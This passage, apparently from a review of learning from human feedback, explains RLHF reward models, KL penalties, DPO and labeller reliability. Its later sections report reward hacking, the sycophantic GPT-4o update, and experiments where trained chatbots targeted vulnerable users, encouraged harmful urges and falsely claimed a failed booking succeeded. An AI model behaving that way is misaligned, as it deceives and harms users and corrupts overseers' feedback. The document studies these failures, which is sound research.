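Christiano and colleagues hid the built-in scores of the robot tasks and games from the agent and used them to measure its progress. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the eight robot tasks as agents trained on the real scores. The seven games were harder. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores, but the contractors gave it credit for getting close.

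The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in score, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison says which of two answers is better but gives neither of them a score. The reward model $r(x, y)$ assigns a number to answer $y$ to request $x$, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to people's choices:

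$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the softmax that the memory network applied to its candidates, but with only two candidates. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment.

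Training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Suppose someone asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*, and the two candidate answers are "Timothy Dalton played James Bond" and "It is a James Bond film". A partly trained reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.5, so it predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. The loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$ if the labeller prefers the first answer and $-\log 0.38 \approx 0.97$ if the labeller prefers the second.

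The correction is larger when the prediction was worse. If training could adjust the two scores directly, with a step size of 1, it would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's by one minus the probability the reward model had given to the labeller's choice. After the expected choice, each score would move by 0.38, to 1.38 and 0.12, and the predicted probability of that choice would rise from 0.62 to 0.78. After the unexpected choice, each score would move by 0.62, to 0.38 and 1.12. The second answer would now have the higher score, and the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer it would be 0.68.

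In practice, training adjusts the network's weights instead of individual scores, so each comparison also changes the scores of answers nobody has compared. The trained reward model takes only a request and one answer as input. It could score a thousand new answers about *Licence to Kill*, or answers about a different film, without more human labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained each language model on 2 million of its own outputs with at most 60,000 human labels. In the 2016 experiment with human teachers, by contrast, 10,000 comments covered 10,000 answers.

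Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences between scores matter and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

### A penalty for drifting

A language model trained only to raise its score may find strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when the model moved away from its starting point, an idea they took from earlier work on music and dialogue. The model in training, $\pi$, maximises

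$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main experiments. Suppose a sensible answer scores 1.5 and has a log-ratio of 2, meaning the trained model is about seven times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The penalty is 0.1, so the final reward is 1.4. A string of repeated cheerful words scores 2.0, but the starting model would almost never have written it, and its log-ratio is 40. The penalty is 2.0, so the final reward is 0.

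When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded a model for text that a sentiment classifier rated positive, it wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty keeps text fluent, but fluent text can still be bad. In one overnight training run, a coding error reversed the reward while the model still stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it in response to any opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice the problem until training had finished.

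The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check how close their training came to the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. If the two answers about *Licence to Kill*, with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, were the only possibilities and started out equally likely, the first would end up with a probability of 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 with $\beta = 0.1$.

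The OpenAI researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to approach this solution. PPO is related to the REINFORCE algorithm used in the 2016 dialogue papers, but it limits how much each update can change the model.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In the style experiments, it continued passages from books, and labellers picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original in 88% of cases for positive style and 86% for description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained to score well on a classifier of product reviews instead of on human judgements of the task itself.

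In summarization, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but it usually lost to a program that simply copied the first three sentences. The model had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Some labellers may have looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model learned what these labellers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

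Ziegler and colleagues checked how often two people picked the same one of four texts:

| Who was choosing | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers disagreed with each other in nearly four cases out of ten. An accurate summary may be incomplete or clumsy, and people weigh such faults differently. An earlier version had used ratings from 1 to 10, which worked no better. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, their standards drifted as the model changed, and careless workers were hard to detect when scores bunched around 7 and 8.

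One remedy Ziegler and colleagues proposed was to ask people to describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still accept that each has found a real one. The proposal resembles the textual feedback in the FAIR experiments, although Ziegler and colleagues did not test it.

### Collecting judgements during training

A central question for learning during use is whether people need to judge the current model or can judge an old one. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated judgements. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model often captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The early clips did not show the situations that a better player reaches.

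For text, the benefit of collecting judgements online depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared online collection, in which labellers judged output from the model as it trained and the reward model was periodically retrained, with offline collection, in which they judged only the original model's output. The two worked equally well for style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The size of this advantage is uncertain because training runs varied a good deal and repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

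Online collection was also hard to manage. Labelling, reward-model training and language-model training ran at the same time, and a fault in any of them could stop the others. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. This is partly why the copying problem went unnoticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a large batch of judgements, training on it, and then collecting another batch on the improved model's output.

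Li and colleagues had also settled on learning in batches in 2016. In both projects, this was more practical than learning continuously. Fresh judgements help when a model has changed, but checking the people who provide them takes time.

### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batched labelling and put much more work into it. They paid labellers by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both groups were choosing between two summaries, where guessing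 would give 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for choices among four.

The resulting models no longer relied on copying. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback tended to write longer summaries, but its rate was still about 65% after adjusting for length.

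The reward model also worked on material it had not been trained on. For summaries of news articles, the larger version's choices matched labellers' 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another. When a summary of a Reddit post was altered to swap who did what, the larger version scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to also collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries for a model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

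### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps to almost anything a customer might ask a language model to write. Contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a contractor who read a request once could provide 6 comparisons by ranking four answers, or 36 by ranking nine. These comparisons trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Finally, the language model was trained with PPO on the reward model's scores, using another 31,000 requests without any human labels.

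Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power originally used to train GPT-3.

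Training on the reward alone made the model worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by also training the model on its original task of predicting ordinary text, but some remained, for example in translation.

Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, but contracted labellers judged the answers, often without knowing why the customer had asked or how the answer would be used. In the FAIR experiments, by contrast, the feedback came from whoever was playing the agent's conversation partner. The labellers' preferences were still reasonably general. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. A separate group of labellers, who had provided no training data, also preferred InstructGPT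 to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Most of the people in both groups were doing paid work for the same vendors, so these results are weaker evidence about the public's preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that, besides comparing answers, labellers could edit them or write critiques of them. The laboratory that had done the FAIR work tried this the same year.

### What the RLHF papers cite

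The 2017 paper cites none of the FAIR dialogue papers, although three of them had appeared the year before. Christiano and colleagues instead trace their method of learning a reward model from comparisons to earlier work on learning from preferences in robotics and other control problems, especially by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their colleagues.

The clearest links are in the 2019 paper, where Ziegler and colleagues cite the self-feeding chatbot as a way to use continuing human feedback without reinforcement learning. They also cite *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* as having reached similar conclusions about batches. They treat the dialogue work as a parallel effort and do not credit it with the method.

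Stiennon and colleagues list the self-feeding chatbot among systems that used human feedback as a reward. Ouyang and colleagues repeat this description and add that such work influenced the research on summaries. This is the strongest statement of influence in the four papers, but it covers a group of studies on dialogue, translation and other tasks. The description fits the chatbot poorly, since Hancock and colleagues used people's suggestions as training examples and never turned them into a reward.

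Another of Weston's papers may be closer to what RLHF needed. It introduced ACUTE-Eval, a 2019 method he developed with Margaret Li and Stephen Roller, in which people evaluate chatbots by comparing whole conversations. Stiennon and colleagues cite it to support their choice of comparisons over ratings. But ACUTE-Eval does not train chatbots, and OpenAI was already using comparisons by 2019. The related-work discussions in the four papers do not mention forward prediction or agents that learn when to ask questions. On this evidence, OpenAI's researchers knew some of the dialogue work and agreed with part of it, but did not get the reward model from it.

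### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods that developers use in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual order as imitation of good answers, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used these three stages for its open models.

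For the preference stage, many developers use DPO, the method that Jin and colleagues applied to rewritten answers. It needs no separate reward model, because its formula follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The preference loss uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request, so the last term cancels. Developers can replace $r$ in the loss with the language model's own probabilities and train on the comparisons directly. The model no longer has to generate answers and have them scored during training, but it learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

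Often a language model chooses between the answers instead of a human labeller, a method called AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. An influential version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles and is then trained on the revisions before reinforcement learning begins.

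According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs that no person or model had judged. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often as before, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the unjudged ones.

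Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This reward is much like the numeric reward used in 2016, which also came from an answer key, but the model must now work out a long solution instead of choosing from a list.

For the many requests that have no answer key, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move towards language models that grade answers against rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has stopped using conventional reward models that output a single number. It uses rules and test cases where results are easy to check. Elsewhere, the model being trained also judges the answers, using a rubric to help it reason about each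 one, and is trained to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

Practice still differs between laboratories. NVIDIA kept a separate RLHF stage in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), alongside reinforcement learning in many simulated environments. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it also produced 279,116 customer-service conversations in which language models played the customer, the assistant and the company's software. Another model judged the conversations, and NVIDIA used the successful ones as training examples to imitate.

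## Where the two routes agree and where they part

In both the FAIR experiments and RLHF, people react to a model's answers and developers train the model on those reactions. The table compares the four FAIR papers with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

| Work | Who gives feedback | In what form | When | How it changes the model | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) | A script that has the answers | Yes or no, corrections, hints, facts; sometimes a reward | Before training, on a scripted student's answers | It imitates rewarded answers, predicts replies, or both | Correct answers to test questions |
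| *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016) | A script, then crowdworkers who see the answer | Comments; rewards from an answer key | Between rounds of answering; one round with people | As above, or with REINFORCE | Correct answers to test questions |
| *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) | A script, then crowdworkers | Rephrasings, hints and facts; a reward less the cost of asking | Before the final answer | The reply joins the memory for that conversation; rewards train the network | Correct answers, and how often the agent asks |
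| *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) | Crowdworkers chatting with the agent | Ordinary messages, suggestions after mistakes, some early ratings | During the chat, with one retraining | It imitates messages and predicts suggestions | Ranking the true reply first among 20 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | Written answers and rankings | Outside the conversation, after the model has answered | It imitates the answers, then learns to score well under a reward model | Labellers' preferences, plus standard tests |

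The results can't be compared directly because the two groups evaluated their models differently, as the last column shows. In 2016 the FAIR researchers checked answers against a key. OpenAI asked labellers which model's answer they preferred. Training had rewarded models on a similar judgement, so a model could do well partly by learning labellers' tastes.

The two groups' methods were more alike than their aims. Both usually trained the model to imitate good answers first, and collected feedback in large batches from people they paid.

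### How much one reaction can teach

The sentence "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" picks one answer out of all the candidates. If there are 10,000 candidates and all are equally likely, it supplies $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A choice between two answers supplies one bit at most, and less if labellers make mistakes. For a labeller who picks the better answer 73% of the time, the figure is

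$$1 + 0.73\log_2 0.73 + 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

Matching one correction would take about 80 such choices. Ranking helps, but not in proportion to the number of comparisons. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so the ranking supplies at most 18.5 bits.

This arithmetic overstates the value of corrections, because all 13 bits concern one film. A comparison provides very little information, but that information may apply to thousands of other requests. For example, it may show that people like an answer to come before its explanation.

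Comparisons are also easy to pool, since they all have the same form. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which Weston co-wrote, describes how Meta developed the model behind its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. One reward model learned only from the pairs on which all three agreed, and another learned from a randomly chosen annotator's verdict on every pair. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the two models picked the preferred reply 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a baseline without this training. Many individual verdicts together can thus train a reward model, evidently despite the disagreements among annotators, though the second model also had more pairs to learn from. When the test used one random annotator's verdicts instead, the two models scored 59.0%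 and 60.2%, and the baseline 59.0%, so one person's choice is too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved.

Feedback given in sentences is harder to combine than votes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message from a user may call for several changes, each suited to different circumstances, or give no sound reason for any lasting change. The user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe is an example. Two people's corrections can also conflict without either being wrong. A developer cannot simply average them, so a person or another model has to interpret them first.

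When a question has a known answer, a correction is clearly more useful than a reward, and in 2016 the film agent learned much more from crowdworkers' comments than from rewards. Tone, length and completeness are matters of degree, so there may be no right answer for a correction to give. In Meta's 2022 experiment with everyday tasks, ratings worked at least as well as comments once the corrected replies were recorded separately.

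### Could forward prediction have scored answers?

A trained reward model can score any number of new answers. Forward prediction produced no comparable model, because Weston removed the layers that predicted the teacher's reply after using them to train the network.

If he had kept them, he could have entered each candidate as the student's answer and scored it by the predicted probability of an approving reply. Someone would have had to mark which replies were approving, but with twelve templates that would have taken a few minutes.

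The network's design is a bigger obstacle. The student's answer affects the predicted reply only through the probability the network gives that answer, so two answers with equal probability get the same prediction. If the network has learned that a high probability goes with "yes", it predicts approval most strongly for the answer it already ranks first. As a reward model, the 2016 network could only have repeated the ranking it already used to answer.

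A language model avoids this problem because it reads the answer as text and predicts the reply from it. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) tests almost exactly this use of forward prediction. The researchers wrote a set $F^+$ of approving messages, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and a set $F^-$ of complaints. They scored an answer $y$ to a request $x$ by how much more readily a language model would expect the praise:

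$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+}\log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-}\log p(f \mid x,y)$$

They used ten messages of praise and ten complaints for each of three aspects of helpfulness, and averaged the three scores. With no further training, Llama-3-8B scored the preferred answer higher in 66.4% of cases, averaged over eight sets of comparisons. Praise alone gave 54.7% and complaints alone 57.5%, so most of the improvement over chance came from contrasting the two.

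The researchers then had GPT-3.5 reword 100,000 evaluations of answers as remarks from a user, and trained the model to predict this written feedback. This raised agreement to 71.0%. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on about a million comparisons, averaged 76.3% on the seven sets it had not trained on. Training Llama-3-8B on data produced with the follow-up score raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 result from 28.7% to 35.2%, while data produced with ArmoRM raised it to 41.4%.

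Predicted replies can therefore supply a reusable score. In this test it was somewhat weaker than the score it was compared with, which used ten times as many human or GPT-4 judgements. The method depends on a language model that has already learned how people respond to good and bad answers, and Weston's network had not learned this.

### Written feedback for a reward model

Developers can use both written feedback and scores. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written feedback to train the scorer. They studied work that an expert can judge well but has no time to judge a hundred thousand times, such as short stories or research plans.

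In their method, a weaker model stands in for the expert as judge. The expert writes detailed assessments of some of the learner's answers and scores each one, and the stand-in learns to reproduce these assessments. The learner trains on the stand-in's scores for a few hundred steps. Then the expert assesses a fresh batch of answers, the stand-in trains on those assessments, and the cycle repeats.

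Ye and Benton first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them, to find out how much it could improve. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method recovered.

| Stand-in judge | Qwen3-8B, short stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Given rubrics based on the expert's feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
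| Trained on fewer written assessments | about 80% | 100% |
| Trained on more written assessments | 100% | 100% |

For the stories, the smallest training budget used up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training. Full recovery took a third as many assessments as direct training for the stories and a tenth as many for the research plans. Rubrics needed even fewer assessments, but for the research plans they did no better than the bare instructions.

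The most relevant comparison is with a stand-in trained only on the expert's scores for the stories. It had as much data as the most successful version, yet within 200 steps of every round, the learner's scores from the stand-in were rising while the expert's opinion of its work was falling. Removing the expert's scores and keeping the written feedback did no harm.

That result favours written feedback, but some of the advantage may come from reasoning before judging. The successful stand-in writes an assessment before giving a score, whereas the scores-only version gives a number at once. Ye and Benton did not test a reward model trained on comparisons, which is what RLHF normally uses. They also ran each method only once or twice, and the "expert" was a Claude Opus model, whose long, thorough assessments may be easier to learn from than a busy person's notes.

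### When some users are trolls

The strongest reason to learn from users is that they know what they wanted. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators follow guidelines that may not match users' priorities. Jin and colleagues add that annotators usually judge isolated requests in an artificial setting, and that how many judgements they provide depends on a labelling budget. Users' requests are also more varied. On a measure of how much requests differ in meaning, those in WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 and 0.848 for two annotated datasets.

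A developer can train annotators, check their work and dismiss the careless ones. Users may be careless too, and some will try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour, as happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Ju, Xu and colleagues, including Weston, measured the damage such people could do in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They used 200 examples labelled by simulated users to train a classifier to recognise offensive messages. Its error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half were "trolls" who reversed 80% of their labels.

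The most effective defence combined two checks. Ju and colleagues split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. They discarded all data from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed. Knowing which user gave each label helps because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly. The two checks together cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for checking labels one at a time and 8% for removing all the trolls' data with perfect knowledge of who they were.

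The defence failed against users who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% with these users, and the two checks raised it to 28%. No honest user had labelled similar messages correctly, so the models had no training examples that contradicted the trolls' labels.

The trolls in this experiment gave only labels, and Ju and colleagues note that corrections, answers to an agent's questions and rankings might each be open to different kinds of abuse. In a small sample of real conversations with BlenderBot 3, judging a message partly by the same user's other messages again worked better than judging it on its own.

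### What users reward

Honest users can also mislead a model. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart, or "love reaction", which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model became bubblier and learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The heart predictor also gave lower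 scores to justified refusals. A signal can be easy to predict, and even correlate with people returning to the product, while measuring only a small part of what makes an answer good.

Nie and colleagues had similar problems with the thumbs-up button. Users seldom clicked it after a clarifying question but did click it after the final answer, so a model trained on clicks favoured long answers over questions. Such training would discourage asking questions, which Li and colleagues tried to teach in 2016. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and used two of them only to help select examples for the model to imitate.

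OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

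OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It published no experiment that separated the changes, so the clicks' role is OpenAI's own diagnosis and not a measured effect.

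Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they are unlikely to expose a fault caused by training on similar feedback. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time and said it would add one.

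Neither account mentions training on what users wrote. The episode is therefore evidence about users as judges, but it doesn't show whether their written corrections would have been safer to train on than their clicks. A user who enjoys flattery also has no reason to correct it.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

By the time a user reacts, the model may have learned a lot about them from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined how a model might use this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues used for learning from likes and dislikes. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback.

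In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs again. Williams and colleagues instructed some users to approve when the chatbot encouraged the urge, and the rest to approve of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the trained model learned to encourage their urges while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It identified them from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target them without that hint.

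In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with software that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the software had done, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity but did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting.

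These experiments show that the behaviour can arise, but they give little evidence of how often it would, because the researchers wrote the harmful incentives into the simulated users and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Still, the behaviour can arise even when few users are susceptible, and a product with millions of users very likely has some.

Annotators are harder to manipulate than users, as Williams and colleagues point out, because a model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what pleases annotators in general but not how to manipulate a particular one. This protection disappears when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as the crowdworkers did in the 2019 chatbot experiment. That agent still had little scope for manipulation because it could only choose from a fixed list of replies.

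Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which learns from users' next messages. By itself, it cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model uses to interpret the message.

### Reward models trained on annotators fail too

Using annotators does not remove the basic problem, which is that a reward model only approximates people's judgements. Training a model too hard against that approximation is called over-optimisation. Ye and Benton give a simple condition for when training still helps. Let $A_{\text{proxy}}$ be how far the reward model scores an answer above the learner's average for that request, and $R_{\text{true}}$ the score the expert would give. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expert's average score changes by approximately

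$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{\text{true}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\bigr]$$

Suppose a learner is equally likely to write any of three stories, which the reward model scores 1 point above average, at the average and 1 point below. If the expert gives them 70, 60 and 50, the expectation is $(70 - 50)/3 \approx 6.7$ and training improves the learner. Training may later fill all three stories with the ornate phrases that the reward model scores highly. If the expert then gives them 58, 60 and 62, the reverse of the reward model's ranking, the expectation is $(58-62)/3 \approx -1.3$, so further training makes the stories worse even though the reward keeps rising.

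Ziegler and colleagues' summariser had a related fault. It learned to copy text because the labellers rewarded copying, which the researchers did not want. Flattery can arise in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model learns to associate agreement with approval, and how the language model then amplifies this association because agreeing reliably earns a high score. Larger models may flatter more, since they are better at inferring what the user believes.

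Nie and colleagues report that reward models usually preferred a new version of Meta's live chatbot to the old one for 50–65% of users' prompts. For version 12 the figure rose to 70.7%, but in a live test the time and effort users put into the chatbot fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Meta afterwards treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning. The failure can't be blamed on annotators' judgements alone. Their preferences were the main part of the reward, but models of user behaviour could also contribute, and Nie and colleagues don't say exactly what went into version 12.

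The two kinds of judge share this weakness, but a company can retrain its labellers and cannot retrain its users.

### Learning in use or in controlled rounds

Weston and his colleagues wanted agents to keep learning for as long as people talked to them. Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh feedback by training two versions of the Meta chatbot from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. In a live test, the version trained on recent prompts raised the depth of users' engagement by 10.6% more than the other did, and its breadth, or how regularly people used the chatbot, by 1.6% more.

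Annotators' judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 chose correctly in 72.5% of test pairs from that batch, but only 57.2% from the next batch, dated 18 October. In the new batch, it chose correctly in 50.3% of the pairs that annotators had judged while chatting with the dialogue model, no better than guessing. After training on the October data as well, it reached 72.1% and 64.4%. New characters, features and model versions had presumably changed what annotators were choosing between.

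None of this requires a model to learn continuously. Meta produced 15 versions of its chatbot in successive rounds. It tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch for seven days against the version then in use. Seven of them increased engagement, and version 12 did not. Retraining in rounds gives developers a fixed version to examine and an earlier one to restore. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o after deciding to do so.

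Training in rounds does not protect against measuring the wrong thing. The flattering model passed OpenAI's trial, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate people over several rounds. Meta's trials measured engagement, which a flattering companion might well increase. Checking also takes human effort. Ye and Benton's experiments with rubrics used most of the expert's assessments to choose rubrics and detect over-optimisation, leaving few for improving the judge.

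The case for learning during use is strongest when the lesson concerns one person. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment, an assistant adopted a simulated user's taste for short summaries within 50 exchanges. If an assistant can learn a real person's taste that quickly, waiting several weeks for the next version would be pointless. A mistake would also affect only that person, as long as each user has a separate model. If everyone shares a model, one person's odd or malicious lesson affects everyone else, so the argument for stopping to check is much stronger.

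### Why RLHF prevailed

No experiment has tried both routes with the same model, people and budget, so explanations of RLHF's success rest partly on inference. The closest to a fair test is Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries, where using a reward model trained on comparisons worked better than training on comments but took far more computation per summary.

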